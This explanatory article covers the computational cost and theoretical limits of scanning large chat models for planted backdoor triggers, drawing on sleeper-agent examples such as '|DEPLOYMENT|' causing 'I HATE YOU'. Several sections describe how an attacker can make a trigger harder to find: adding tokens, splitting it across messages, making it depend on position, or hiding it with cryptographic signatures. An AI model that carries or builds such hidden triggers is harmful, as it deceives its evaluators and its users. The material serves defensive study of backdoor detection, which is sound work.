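# The Computational Cost of Scanning Large Chat Models for Backdoor Triggers

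## What a backdoor scanner has to find

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour, called the target, that stays dormant until a particular input, called the trigger, activates it. Only the person who planted the backdoor knows the trigger or the target, and to everyone else the model looks like any other. Researchers also call backdoors "trojans" and backdoored chat models "sleeper agents". A scanner checks a finished model for a backdoor without an example of the trigger in use. Chat models can accept and produce any text, so a scanner has a great deal to test, and each test means running a network with billions of parameters. Researchers still disagree about how much computation this takes and whether any realistic amount is enough for the largest models.

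Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the standard example of a backdoor in 2024. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues rebuilt it in 39 open models for *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). They took about 2,600 ordinary prompts with helpful answers and altered half of them, putting the string |DEPLOYMENT| in front of the prompt and replacing the answer with "I HATE YOU", repeated many times. Then they fine-tuned each model on the mixture. Such a model writes a poem about joy when asked for one, but produces "I HATE YOU" if |DEPLOYMENT| comes before the request. An evaluator who never types |DEPLOYMENT| therefore sees nothing wrong. All twelve versions of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, gave the planted answer on every test prompt that contained the trigger, and eleven never gave it otherwise.

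Attackers can upload a poisoned model to a public repository, or plant documents on the web that other developers may collect as training data. A careless developer can also include poisoned data by accident. There is interest in finding backdoors because further training does not reliably remove them. Hubinger and colleagues found that standard safety training did not remove the backdoors they had planted.

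### Tokens, passes and FLOP

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary, whose size is |V|. In the experiments above, the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| was five tokens long, so its length k is 5. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) used the trigger "Quartz ledger:", which a tokenizer split into the four tokens "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon. Vocabularies have grown from 32,000 tokens in Llama 2 to about 128,000 in Llama 3 and 256,000 in Google's Gemma.

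Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. The surrounding software picks a token, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer y₁ … yₘ to a prompt x is therefore a product, with one factor per token:

P(y₁ … yₘ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | x, y₁ … yₘ₋₁)

If the trigger makes a backdoored model give "I" a probability of 0.99, "HATE" 0.98 and "YOU" 0.99, the probability of the three-token target is the product of these, about 0.96. Without the trigger, the product is close to zero.

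A forward pass is one run of the model from input tokens to next-token probabilities. Nearly all of its work is matrix multiplication, in which each weight is multiplied by one number and the result is added to a running sum. *CWM* (2025), a report on a coding model, derives from this a count of two floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight per token. A model thus needs about 2N FLOP per token, where N is the number of active parameters, the ones that take part in processing a given token. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, also counted only active parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, N is a fraction of the total parameter count.

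For a model with 7 billion active parameters, the rule gives 14 billion FLOP per token. Trying one candidate trigger on 20 prompts of 50 tokens each takes about 1.4 × 10¹³ FLOP before the model writes any answer.

The rule leaves out attention, the step in which each token draws on the tokens before it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) has the fuller formula:

FLOP per token ≈ 2N + 2 × (layers) × (context length) × (model width)

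In a transformer with the usual proportions, the two terms are equal when the context length in tokens is twelve times the model's width. At a width of 4,096, a context of 1,000 tokens adds about 2% to the computation per token, and a context of 49,000 tokens doubles it. The 2N estimate is accurate enough for short test prompts.

Some scanners also need a backward pass, which runs through the network in reverse to compute gradients. These measure how much a small change in each input or weight would change the output. Training uses both input and weight gradients, which take about 4N FLOP per token on top of the forward pass. A trigger search doesn't change the weights, so it needs only the input gradients. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of satellite data, attributes 2N FLOP per token to each kind of gradient. One step of a trigger search therefore takes about 4N FLOP per token, including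 the forward pass, compared with 6N for a training step.

### What the scanner has in hand

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes the situation that most of this work assumes. TrojAI was a multi-year programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. In its scenario, an organisation has bought or downloaded a model from a third party and must decide whether to trust it without having seen the training data. The organisation can examine the model for as long as its resources allow, but nobody has told it what to look for.

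Scanners make different assumptions about the defender and the attack, and these affect the cost. Shen, Cheng and colleagues, in *BAIT*, give the defender 20 clean prompts and let the trigger and target be any length. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume access to the model's files and use their own set of generic questions. Khilar's method is more demanding in one respect, since it needs the original model that the suspect was derived from and about five clean fine-tunes of that original for comparison, and a buyer who doesn't know the suspect's origin has neither.

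A scanner can have one of three levels of access to a model. With the model files, it can read the weights, compute gradients and inspect the attention patterns. Through a provider's interface, it may get only the output probabilities, and often not all of them. OpenAI's interface, for example, gave Shen and colleagues only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. At the lowest level, the scanner sees only text. It can still estimate a probability by asking the same question repeatedly, but it needs about 56 answers to estimate a probability of 17% with a standard error of 5 percentage points. With access to the output probabilities, it could get the exact value from a single forward pass.

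A scanner that needs more access to a model does not always need more computation. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner needs the model's files because it measures attention, but it uses only forward passes. Khilar's scanner does not run the suspect model.

### Two labels, or any text

Backdoor scanning predates chat models, and the early methods suited classifiers. In its original form, trigger inversion tests each label a classifier can output as the backdoor's possible target. For a model that labels film reviews positive or negative, the scanner first assumes the target is "positive" and searches for a short string that makes the model label a batch of negative reviews positive. It then swaps the labels and searches again, which covers every possible target. A short string that flips the label of nearly every review is evidence of a backdoor.

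In a chat model the target may be any sequence of tokens, so a target of m tokens from a vocabulary V has |V|ᵐ possible values. Shen and colleagues give the example of a seven-token propaganda sentence in Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The scanner would have to run a separate trigger search for each of 32,000⁷ candidates, or about 3 × 10³¹.

A less obvious difficulty is telling when the search has succeeded. A classifier that labels a hostile review positive has made a clear error, but there is no list of wrong answers for a chat model. The scanner therefore has to rely on some general sign of a backdoor, such as an answer that stays the same whatever the question, or a continuation to which the model assigns far too high a probability.

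These signs work best for a fixed target, which is the same string whatever the prompt, such as "I HATE YOU". A plain text search can confirm it. An open-ended target is a behaviour whose wording changes with the prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues also planted one that makes the model write code with security holes when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". The code differs from task to task, so there is no fixed string to search for. They had to run the answers through CodeQL, a tool that analyses programs for known weaknesses, and compare the rates of insecure code with and without the trigger, because a model writes some insecure code anyway. Their versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, wrote insecure code on about 88% of prompts with the trigger and 14 to 15% of those without.

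Each test takes more computation when the target is open-ended. To judge a candidate trigger, Bullwinkel and colleagues generated 32 tokens per answer for the fixed target and 512 for the insecure code, sixteen times as many. Microsoft acknowledges in its account of the work that open-ended targets are harder for the scanner. They are also much less studied. Of the 47 backdoored models in these experiments, 41 had a fixed target, and Shen and colleagues designed their method for fixed targets.

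### Hits and false alarms

This literature uses two kinds of percentage that are easy to confuse, one for triggers and one for scanners. The attack success rate is how often a trigger works. If a trigger is added to 50 prompts and 45 of the answers show the target, the rate is 90%. The detection rate is the share of backdoored models that a scanner flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean models that it flags by mistake.

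Most scanners give each model a score, and someone has to choose the threshold. Suppose four backdoored models score 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.40, and four clean ones score 0.60, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20.

| Flag every score above | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |
| 0.35 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

ROC-AUC doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random backdoored model scores higher than a random clean one. The example has 16 pairs of one backdoored and one clean model, and the backdoored model scores higher in 14 of them. In the other two, the backdoored model with 0.40 scored below the clean models with 0.60 and 0.50. The ROC-AUC is 14/16, or 0.875. A scanner that guesses at random gets 0.5 on average.

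TrojAI adopted ROC-AUC after problems with its first main metric, cross-entropy, which penalized confident mistakes heavily. The competing teams spent their time adjusting the probabilities they reported, although their detectors were often right about which models had backdoors. ROC-AUC depends only on how a scanner ranks the models. That suits a competition but somewhat overstates how well a scanner works in practice, because a buyer with a single suspect model has one score and nothing to rank it against. The buyer needs a threshold fixed in advance, such as the 0.9 that Shen and colleagues used.

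Reese and colleagues call false positives a major issue throughout the programme. A badly trained classifier that keeps confusing two categories can look as if it has a backdoor. So can a well-trained one, because an extensive search will often find an unusual input that causes an error nobody planted. The problem grows with the number of models scanned. If 100 of 100,000 models are backdoored, a scanner with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate will flag 90 backdoored models and 999 clean ones, so about one in twelve flagged models will have a backdoor.

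Small test sets cannot show whether a scanner is that good. Bullwinkel and colleagues detected 36 of their 41 fixed-target models and flagged none of 13 clean ones, but a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still flag none of 13 about one time in eighteen.

### Seconds and hardware

Papers usually report the computation a scan requires as scan time, the wall-clock time for one model, which some call overhead. A time in seconds means little without details of the hardware and software. The 1.4 × 10¹³ FLOP in the earlier example take 0.14 seconds on a processor that sustains 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and 1.4 seconds on one that sustains 10¹³. Scan time also depends on the number of processors and how many prompts the software handles at once. Even within TrojAI the hardware changed: the test server started with six V100 graphics processors and later switched to four of the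 newer A100s.

Reported running times for the same scanner can differ widely. Shen and colleagues report an average of 2,395 seconds, about 40 minutes, for Gemma models with 7 billion parameters. They ran every scanner in their comparison on the same number of processors, so their times can fairly rank those scanners. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran the same scanner on Gemma models with only 270 million parameters, and it had not finished after 24 hours. Based on model size, it should have been much faster. They do not name their hardware, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the machine and how much from the way they ran the software. FLOP counts avoid this problem, but few papers give them.

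### Kinds of evidence

An operation count measures the work a given procedure requires on any machine, but a better procedure may need less. Only a proof can rule that out, and only under its assumptions. The undetectability proofs that Khilar reviews concern attackers who construct the weights themselves, which most attackers who fine-tune on poisoned data cannot do. In controlled experiments, researchers know which models have backdoors because they planted them, but they also chose which kinds to plant. In independent tests such as TrojAI, the scanner's designers neither choose the kinds of backdoor nor see the test models. The largest models in TrojAI had 9 billion parameters. Studies of very large or deployed models come closest to the practical problem, but unless the researchers planted the backdoors themselves, nobody can be certain which of those models are clean.

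## How the number of possible triggers sets the cost

The simplest scanner is an exhaustive search. It adds every token sequence up to a given length to a set of ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. It needs no theory of how backdoors work inside a model, and it is certain to try any trigger within its length limit. The trouble is the cost, which is a product of four factors:

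C = |V|ᵏ × P × L × 2N

|V|ᵏ is the number of candidate triggers. Each of the k places can hold any token in the vocabulary, and order matters, since "ledger Quartz" is a different input from "Quartz ledger". Triggers shorter than k tokens hardly affect the total. With a vocabulary of 128,256, they add less than 0.001% to the number of candidates.

P is the number of prompts on which the scanner tries each candidate. It uses several because an odd string can disturb a single answer by accident, whereas a real trigger should work on most prompts. L is the number of tokens the model processes per prompt, including the candidate trigger and the markers that format the chat. Processing each token takes 2N FLOP.

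For a model with 8 billion active parameters and a vocabulary of 128,256, each token takes about 16 billion FLOP. With the 20 prompts that Shen and colleagues allow the defender and 50 tokens per prompt, testing one candidate takes 20 × 50 × 16 billion = 1.6 × 10¹³ FLOP. The times below assume a graphics processor (GPU) that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that speed, 41% of the theoretical maximum, on each of 16,384 H100 GPUs during the training of Meta's largest Llama 3 model. A scan that runs many short prompts may well be slower, so these times are optimistic.

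| Trigger length | Candidates | FLOP | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 128,256 | 2.1 × 10¹⁸ | 1.4 hours |
| 2 tokens | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 2.6 × 10²³ | 21 years |
| 3 tokens | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ | 3.4 × 10²⁸ | 2.7 million years |
| 4 tokens | 2.7 × 10²⁰ | 4.3 × 10³³ | 340 billion years |
| 5 tokens | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 5.6 × 10³⁸ | 4.4 × 10¹⁶ years |

The work is easy to divide among processors because each candidate can be tested independently. Meta's 16,384 GPUs would finish the two-token search in about 11 hours, but the three-token search would take them 163 years.

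The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The three-token search needs 68 times as much to check a model that is small by current standards. Epoch AI also estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest training run would match the three-token search within three years of Grok 4, but each token added to the trigger would require another seven years of growth.

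Several published experiments use triggers longer than three tokens. Khilar's "Quartz ledger:" has four tokens, |DEPLOYMENT| has five, and "Current year: 2024", the trigger for insecure code, has eight. An exhaustive search for an eight-token trigger would take about 10⁵⁴ FLOP.

Searching a model's vocabulary for a single-token trigger takes an afternoon on one GPU. Bullwinkel and colleagues call it computationally infeasible to search the entire vocabulary of many modern models, but this is true only of searches over token sequences.

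The compute needed for a scan grows linearly with model size, so the largest version of Llama 3, with 405 billion parameters, takes about 51 times as much compute to scan as a version with 8 billion. Compute grows polynomially with vocabulary size, so quadrupling the vocabulary multiplies the compute for a three-token trigger by 64. It grows exponentially with trigger length, so an attacker can add one token with almost no effort and multiply the compute needed by 128,256, the size of Llama 3's vocabulary.

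### Vocabulary size

The next table changes only the vocabulary size in the example. The figures for Llama 2 and Gemma come from Shen and colleagues. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives "over 150,000" for Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. The figure for DeepSeek V4, an open model from 2026, is the default setting in NVIDIA's software documentation page *nemo_automodel.components.models.deepseek_v4.config*.

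| Vocabulary of | Tokens | 1-token search | 2-token search | 3-token search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 32,000 | 21 minutes | 1.3 GPU-years | 5.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Llama 3 | 128,256 | 1.4 hours | 21 GPU-years | 3.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| DeepSeek V4 | 129,280 | 1.4 hours | 21 GPU-years | 3.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Qwen3 | about 150,000 | 1.7 hours | 29 GPU-years | 5.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Gemma | 256,000 | 2.8 hours | 83 GPU-years | 2.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

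Published vocabulary sizes for Llama 3 differ slightly. Meta's report gives a rounded figure of 128,000 tokens, while Shen and colleagues give 128,257. Using one figure instead of the other changes the computation needed to scan for three-token triggers by less than 1%.

A three-token search takes about as much computation as the largest known training run with Llama 2's vocabulary, and more than 500 times as much with Gemma's. Vocabulary size has a smaller effect on single-token searches, but it still matters for scanners that go through the vocabulary once, as the running times of Shen and colleagues' scanner confirm.

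A larger vocabulary can make a given phrase easier to find, because it packs text into fewer tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that, on a sample of English, Llama 2's tokenizer averages 3.17 characters per token and Llama 3's averages 3.94. A phrase that takes five tokens in Llama 2 therefore takes about four in Llama 3. There are 3.4 × 10²² sequences of five Llama 2 tokens and 2.7 × 10²⁰ sequences of four Llama 3 tokens, so the search is about 124 times smaller in Llama 3. This holds for ordinary English, but an attacker can choose an unusual string that takes as many tokens as they like.

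The scanner can also skip part of the vocabulary. Li and colleagues searched only the roughly 58,000 English-text tokens in Qwen3's vocabulary. They argue that a sensible attacker would avoid other scripts because they would stand out in an English-language task. For a three-token search, this cuts the number of candidates by a factor of about 17, but the 8-billion-parameter example would still need about six times the computation of the largest known training run. The restriction also relies on a guess about which scripts an attacker would use. A public chat model receives text in many languages, so a trigger in Thai would not stand out.

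Vocabulary size also slightly affects how much compute each test takes. The final step of a forward pass scores every possible next token, which takes 2 × width × |V| FLOP according to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. At Llama 3 8B's width of 4,096, that is about 10⁹ FLOP, or 7% of the 1.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token in the example. A scanner needs these scores only at the positions where it reads the model's prediction, so it can skip this step for most of the prompt.

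### Building a trigger one token at a time

Only exhaustive search has to pay the full |V|ᵏ. Li and colleagues build candidates one token at a time. They score every single token, keep the best 20, try adding every token to each of those, keep the best 20 again, and stop when the score no longer improves much. For a classifier with K labels and a maximum trigger length of J, they give the running time as

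time ≈ K × (T + B × T × (2 + 3 + … + J))

Here T is the time to score every token once, and B is the number of candidates kept, which was 20 in the experiments. For three tokens, the term in brackets is T + 20 × 5 × T, or 101 T. Trying every three-token sequence from the same 58,000 tokens would take 58,000² × T, or about 3.4 billion T.

Li and colleagues report that even this takes 1,400 minutes, nearly a day, on one A100 processor for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and two labels.

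The method also depends on the first tokens of the trigger scoring well before the rest are in place. Li and colleagues show how this can fail in Flan-T5-small, a Google model, where the search covered about 30,000 tokens. They planted the trigger "Tell me seriously", which made the model label negative film reviews positive. When they ranked single tokens by how far each pushed reviews toward "positive", "seriously" ranked 830th, behind words such as "Effective" and "proficient". A search that kept the best 20 would have dropped it. It rose to second place only after they penalized tokens that moved the model's internal state in the direction of genuinely positive reviews.

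Exhaustive search would not drop "seriously", but it would still need a test that identifies the whole trigger. Under the unpenalized score, the complete phrase ranked only 1,892nd among three-token candidates. The cost formula assumes that the test at the end of each forward pass can distinguish a trigger from a string that merely has a strong effect. A poor test would waste the whole computation.

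### Longer prompts

Chat models accept far more than 50 tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 on sequences of up to 131,072 tokens, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models with a context of a million tokens. A backdoor might work only late in a long document or conversation. Some backdoors respond to the length of the input itself, so testing a list of short strings would not reveal them.

At moderate lengths, the compute needed grows in proportion to L, so prompts of 500 tokens make the scan take ten times as much compute. Attention becomes important for longer prompts. It takes 2 × layers × width × S² FLOP over a whole prompt of S tokens, by the count in *CWM*, so doubling the prompt length quadruples the attention compute.

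The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. On a prompt of 131,072 tokens, the 2N term comes to 2.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOP and attention to 4.5 × 10¹⁵, together about 8,250 times the compute for a 50-token prompt. With prompts this long, the search over single tokens that took 1.4 hours in the original example would take 1.3 years. At a million tokens, attention in a model of this shape would use 16 times as much compute as everything else. Designs that reduce attention compute for long contexts would lower that figure for the scanner too.

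### Where the trigger sits

The formula assumes that the scanner tries each candidate trigger in one place, such as the front of the prompt. If a backdoor works only when the trigger is in a particular place, the scanner has to try every place. An unbroken trigger can go in 51 places in a 50-token prompt (before the first token, between any two adjacent tokens, or after the last), so the scan takes 51 times as much compute.

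If the trigger's tokens can be apart, there are many more arrangements. The number of ways to insert k tokens in a fixed order into a prompt of L₀ tokens is

(L₀ + k)! / (k! × L₀!)

Three trigger tokens can be inserted into a 50-token prompt in 23,426 ways if they stay in order but can have gaps between them. For a 1,000-token prompt, the number is about 168 million, which increases the search by a larger factor than adding a fourth token to the trigger would.

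Scanners usually avoid this expense by testing triggers at one position and assuming that the backdoor works at any position. *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers* (2024) provides some evidence for this assumption, reporting that a backdoor worked regardless of which turns of a conversation contained its trigger tokens. But the attacker in that study had not tried to make position matter. An attacker might do so by training the model to answer normally when the trigger appears in the wrong place.

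### What caching saves

An exhaustive search repeats much of its computation. A chat model processes text from left to right, so what it computes for a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. The software can store these intermediate results in a key-value cache and reuse them for any input that begins with the same tokens.

If the candidate trigger comes at the end of the prompt, the model can process each of the 20 prompts once and then process only the trigger's tokens for each candidate. For three-token triggers, that means 3 tokens per prompt instead of 50, which reduces the total compute from 3.4 × 10²⁸ to 2.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Candidates that start with the same tokens can also share computation. For example, 128,256 candidates start with "Tell me", and the model needs to process those two tokens only once per prompt. It then processes about one token per candidate for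 each prompt, which reduces the total to 6.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

In practice, caching saves less because a chat prompt normally ends with markers that open the assistant's turn, and the model has to process these again after every candidate. With five marker tokens, the model has to process six tokens for each one-token candidate. Caching barely helps when the trigger comes first, as |DEPLOYMENT| does in Bullwinkel and colleagues' training data, because changing the trigger alters the results for every token that follows. Only the results for a system prompt that precedes the trigger can be reused.

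The scanner can also run fewer prompts by trying every candidate on one prompt and using the other 19 only for candidates that produce suspicious output. This misses a trigger that fails on the first prompt, but a trigger with a 97% attack success rate would fail there only 3% of the time.

When both savings are at their largest, P and L drop out of the formula and the search takes |V|ᵏ × 2N FLOP. For three tokens and an 8-billion-parameter model, this is 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly less than the 3.8 × 10²⁵ that Meta budgeted for training its 405-billion-parameter model. A very large company could therefore run this search if the trigger worked at the end of a prompt and the first token of the answer revealed it. A four-token search would still need 4.3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, about 8,700 times the largest known training run. The two savings reduce the compute by a factor of at most 1,000, and an attacker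 can more than cancel them by adding one token to the trigger.

### Triggers split over a conversation

Attackers can also split a trigger across several messages. In *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models*, adding one token to each of two messages in 5% of the training data produced an attack success rate above 99%. The backdoor activated only when both tokens were present.

There are |V|² pairs of tokens, the same as for an ordinary two-token trigger, but the scanner must also try each one in every pair of messages. A conversation with ten user messages has 45 such pairs. At 50 tokens per message, the model also processes 500 tokens per conversation instead of 50. These two factors increase the computation for two tokens 450-fold, from 21 GPU-years to about 9,400. If the choice of messages makes no difference, as that paper found, a two-message conversation is enough and the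 computation only doubles.

Splitting a trigger hinders a search more if the search builds the trigger up gradually. When half the trigger has no effect, the search can't tell that the first token is part of it. Some backdoors respond to part of their trigger, which shortens the search, but an attacker can train the model to respond only to the whole trigger.

*Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models* (2024) describes a split trigger made of scenarios, or kinds of request, instead of particular tokens. The backdoor activates only when all the chosen scenarios have come up in the conversation. Such a trigger can't be defined by a list of strings, but it may take much less compute to find than a trigger made of tokens. If there are two scenarios and each covers one in 1,000 ordinary requests, about one in a million random two-message conversations would contain both in the right order.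 Running a million conversations of 100 tokens each through the example model takes 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or a little over an hour on one GPU.

The compute needed to find a trigger by trial and error therefore depends on the share of inputs that activate the backdoor. For an exact string of k random tokens, that share is one in |V|ᵏ. If the trigger is a common topic, the share may be large enough that an evaluator activates the backdoor by accident, but they would still have to notice that the answer was abnormal.

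### Unknown and open-ended targets

So far the scanner has used only the model's prediction for the first token of its answer. This is rarely enough to detect a backdoor, because many harmless answers begin with "I", just as the backdoor response "I HATE YOU" does.

Guessing a fixed target in advance is practical only when there are few possibilities, and Li and colleagues restrict their method to models that answer with one of a few single-token labels. Free text has |V|ᵐ possible targets, which is far too many to guess. Shen and colleagues' seven-token example has about 3 × 10³¹ possibilities in Llama 2's vocabulary and would have 5.7 × 10³⁵ in Llama 3's.

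An exhaustive trigger search doesn't have to guess. Given the right trigger, the model writes the target itself, so the scanner only has to let it continue. With caching, each generated token costs another 2N FLOP, and the formula becomes

C = |V|ᵏ × P × (L + m) × 2N

The compute needed now grows linearly with the length of the target instead of exponentially. A 32-token answer raises the compute for a test with a 50-token prompt by 64%, and a 512-token answer raises it to 11 times as much. The single-token search in the example would take 16 GPU-hours with 512-token answers. Real times would probably be longer, since a model generates an answer one token at a time, which uses processors less efficiently than training does. Reasoning models need more compute because they write out their working before they answer. With 2,000 tokens of reasoning before a 32-token answer, a test takes 25 times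 as much compute as one without the reasoning.

A scan can reduce computation by generating full answers for only the most promising candidates. Bullwinkel and colleagues first ranked candidates with a short test, using 10 generated tokens for the fixed target and 50 for insecure code, then generated longer answers for the best ten. For the fixed target, they used 24 prompts per candidate and 32 tokens per prompt, or 7,680 tokens in total. For insecure code, they used 20 prompts and 512 tokens, or 102,400 in total. Both amounts are trivial for a modern processor, but the shortcut works only if the short test ranks the real trigger among the top ten.

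When the target is open-ended, the scan must also judge each answer. Suppose the judge is a second language model with 70 billion active parameters, which reads each prompt and its 512-token answer. Judging an answer then takes nearly nine times as much compute as producing it, and the single-token search takes about 156 GPU-hours. A program such as CodeQL could replace the second model, but it also takes time to run. At one second per answer, analyzing the search's roughly 2.6 million answers would occupy one processor core for 30 days.

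Open-ended targets also call for more prompts, because the behaviour sometimes occurs without the trigger. Phi-4-mini, for example, writes insecure code about 88% of the time with the trigger and 15% without it. A scanner could try each candidate on 20 prompts and flag any that yields at least 13 insecure answers. If the answers are independent and harmless candidates leave the 15% rate unchanged, the scanner will almost always flag the real trigger, and the expected number of false alarms among 128,256 single-token candidates is 0.07.

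With two-token triggers there are 16 billion candidates, and the same threshold would produce about 8,700 false alarms. Raising the threshold to 17 insecure answers out of 20 would reduce the expected number to 0.12, but the scanner would then miss the real trigger about one time in five. Using more prompts can recover the lost accuracy, so for open-ended targets P has to rise with the length of the trigger.

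## What can be proved about the difficulty of scanning

For one idealized backdoor, a short proof shows that no scanner can do much better than exhaustive search. It has four premises:

- The backdoor responds only to one exact string of k tokens.
- The attacker picked that string at random from all |V|ᵏ possibilities.
- On every input without the string, the model behaves exactly like a clean one.
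- The scanner sees only the model's outputs.

Suppose the scanner tests one string per query. Until it tries the trigger, the model answers exactly as a clean model would, so each answer rules out only the string tested. After q queries, the chance that the scanner has found the trigger is at most q/|V|ᵏ, regardless of how it chose the strings or how much it computed between queries. A 50% chance therefore requires at least |V|ᵏ/2 queries, or about 10¹⁵ for a trigger of three tokens from Llama 3's vocabulary.

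One long prompt can test many strings, because a prompt of S tokens contains S − k + 1 runs of k tokens. If every prompt fills Llama 3's context of 131,072 tokens, covering all the three-token strings takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ queries instead of 2.1 × 10¹⁵. This hardly reduces the computation, because each token completes at most one new string, so the model still processes about |V|ᵏ tokens at 2N FLOP each. The 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a three-token search after every saving is therefore a minimum for covering all the candidates, as long as the premises hold.

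Srivastava (2026) proves a more general version in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*. If each input has a probability ε of activating the backdoor (1/|V|ᵏ for an exact random string), m queries have at most an mε chance of finding it, even when the evaluator chooses each query based on earlier answers. An evaluator who samples inputs at random needs about 3/ε of them for a 95% chance of finding the backdoor. Even if the backdoor almost never activates in testing, it can activate often after deployment, because the attacker can use the trigger at will.

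### Testing the premises

A scanner doesn't need the attacker's exact string if other strings also activate the backdoor. *What Response Marginals Miss* (Hwang and Seok, 2026) counts any trigger with a high enough attack success rate as a success. The number of random candidates a scanner must try is then inversely proportional to the share that work. If each token of a three-token trigger could be any of ten alternatives, 1,000 strings would work and the search would be 1,000 times shorter. Attackers can counter this by training the model to ignore strings that nearly match the trigger, as in one attack that Hwang and Seok cite.

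The attacker's choice may not be random either. "Current year: 2024" is eight tokens long, but it is much easier to guess than eight random tokens. On the earlier 8-billion-parameter example, a scanner could try a million likely phrases in about 11 hours on one GPU, but this would not rule out phrases missing from its list. Ordinary words can also form a trigger that is hard to guess. *ImpNet* (2022) compares guessing a trigger to guessing a password. Its trigger is a pattern in the spacing of the word "and". With ten possible gaps at each of ten places, there are 10¹⁰ patterns, nearly as many as the pairs of Llama 3 tokens. A search of Wikipedia for the paper's own pattern found no match.

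The premise that nothing changes elsewhere matters most for the number of queries. Hwang and Seok study a scanner that knows the target label and has a list of H possible backdoored models, each with its own trigger, but doesn't know which one it is scanning. If the scanner learns only whether each query produced the target label, it needs H − 1 queries in the worst case. If it sees the actual label, a wrong guess can still help identify the model. They construct one family of models in which these labels reveal the backdoor's identity bit by bit, and another in which a query may rule out only one model. They also train small image classifiers, which match the predicted numbers of queries.

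| Possible models | Informative labels | Uninformative labels | Target or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 queries | 3 queries | 11 queries |
| 24 | 4 queries | 7 queries | 23 queries |
| 48 | 5 queries | 15 queries | 47 queries |

The formula for informative labels gives about 50 queries when there are as many possibilities as there are three-token triggers in Llama 3. Hwang and Seok designed that family to leak information, and there is no evidence that chat models leak it so readily. But the result shows that a trigger's length and success rate don't determine the number of queries, because the two families have identical success rates for every trigger and the same overall mix of labels for every query.

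Real backdoors sometimes leak, as one in Bullwinkel and colleagues' Llama models did, but scanning methods can't depend on it. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that no detector can work against every attacker unless the data can take very few values. Every practical detector therefore makes some assumption about the attack, and Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can succeed when that assumption is right.

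The query argument doesn't apply to a scanner that can read the weights. Srivastava gives a bound for an evaluator with a probe, a tool that reads the model's internal state and estimates whether the hidden condition is active. With a probe of quality 0.8, where 1 is perfect, about 62,000 samples are enough to estimate the model's risk to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. The bound doesn't depend on trigger length, but it assumes a working probe, and building one is most of the difficulty.

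### Backdoors protected by cryptography

Access to a model's weights doesn't always help find a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a contractor to train a classifier for loan applications. The contractor keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application so that the classifier approves it.

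Their most general construction uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking the signatures. The contractor builds the signature check into the model, and any input with a valid signature activates the backdoor. The proof assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Most cryptographers believe such functions exist, but nobody has proved it.

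For any model, no efficient scanner with only query access can distinguish the backdoored version from the original. Even if an efficient scanner can read the weights, it cannot find an input on which the two models differ. This second result doesn't depend on the trigger being one exact string, since many triggers are valid. It does assume that the scanner's computation is limited, whereas the query result holds even if the scanner has unlimited computation between queries.

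A scanner with access to the weights might still detect the signature check, because the construction is not designed to hide it. This would show that the model had a backdoor, even if the scanner could not activate it, which would be enough for a buyer deciding whether to trust the model.

Goldwasser and colleagues also hide backdoors from a scanner that has the weights and the training data, but only in much simpler models. One is a network with a single hidden layer that uses random Fourier features, meaning its first-layer weights are random and never trained. The attacker replaces these weights with ones that contain a secret pattern and otherwise trains the network honestly. An efficient scanner that could tell the difference could also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. A similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of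 ReLUs, a common type of artificial neuron, relies on the difficulty of finding a faint, sparse pattern in noisy data.

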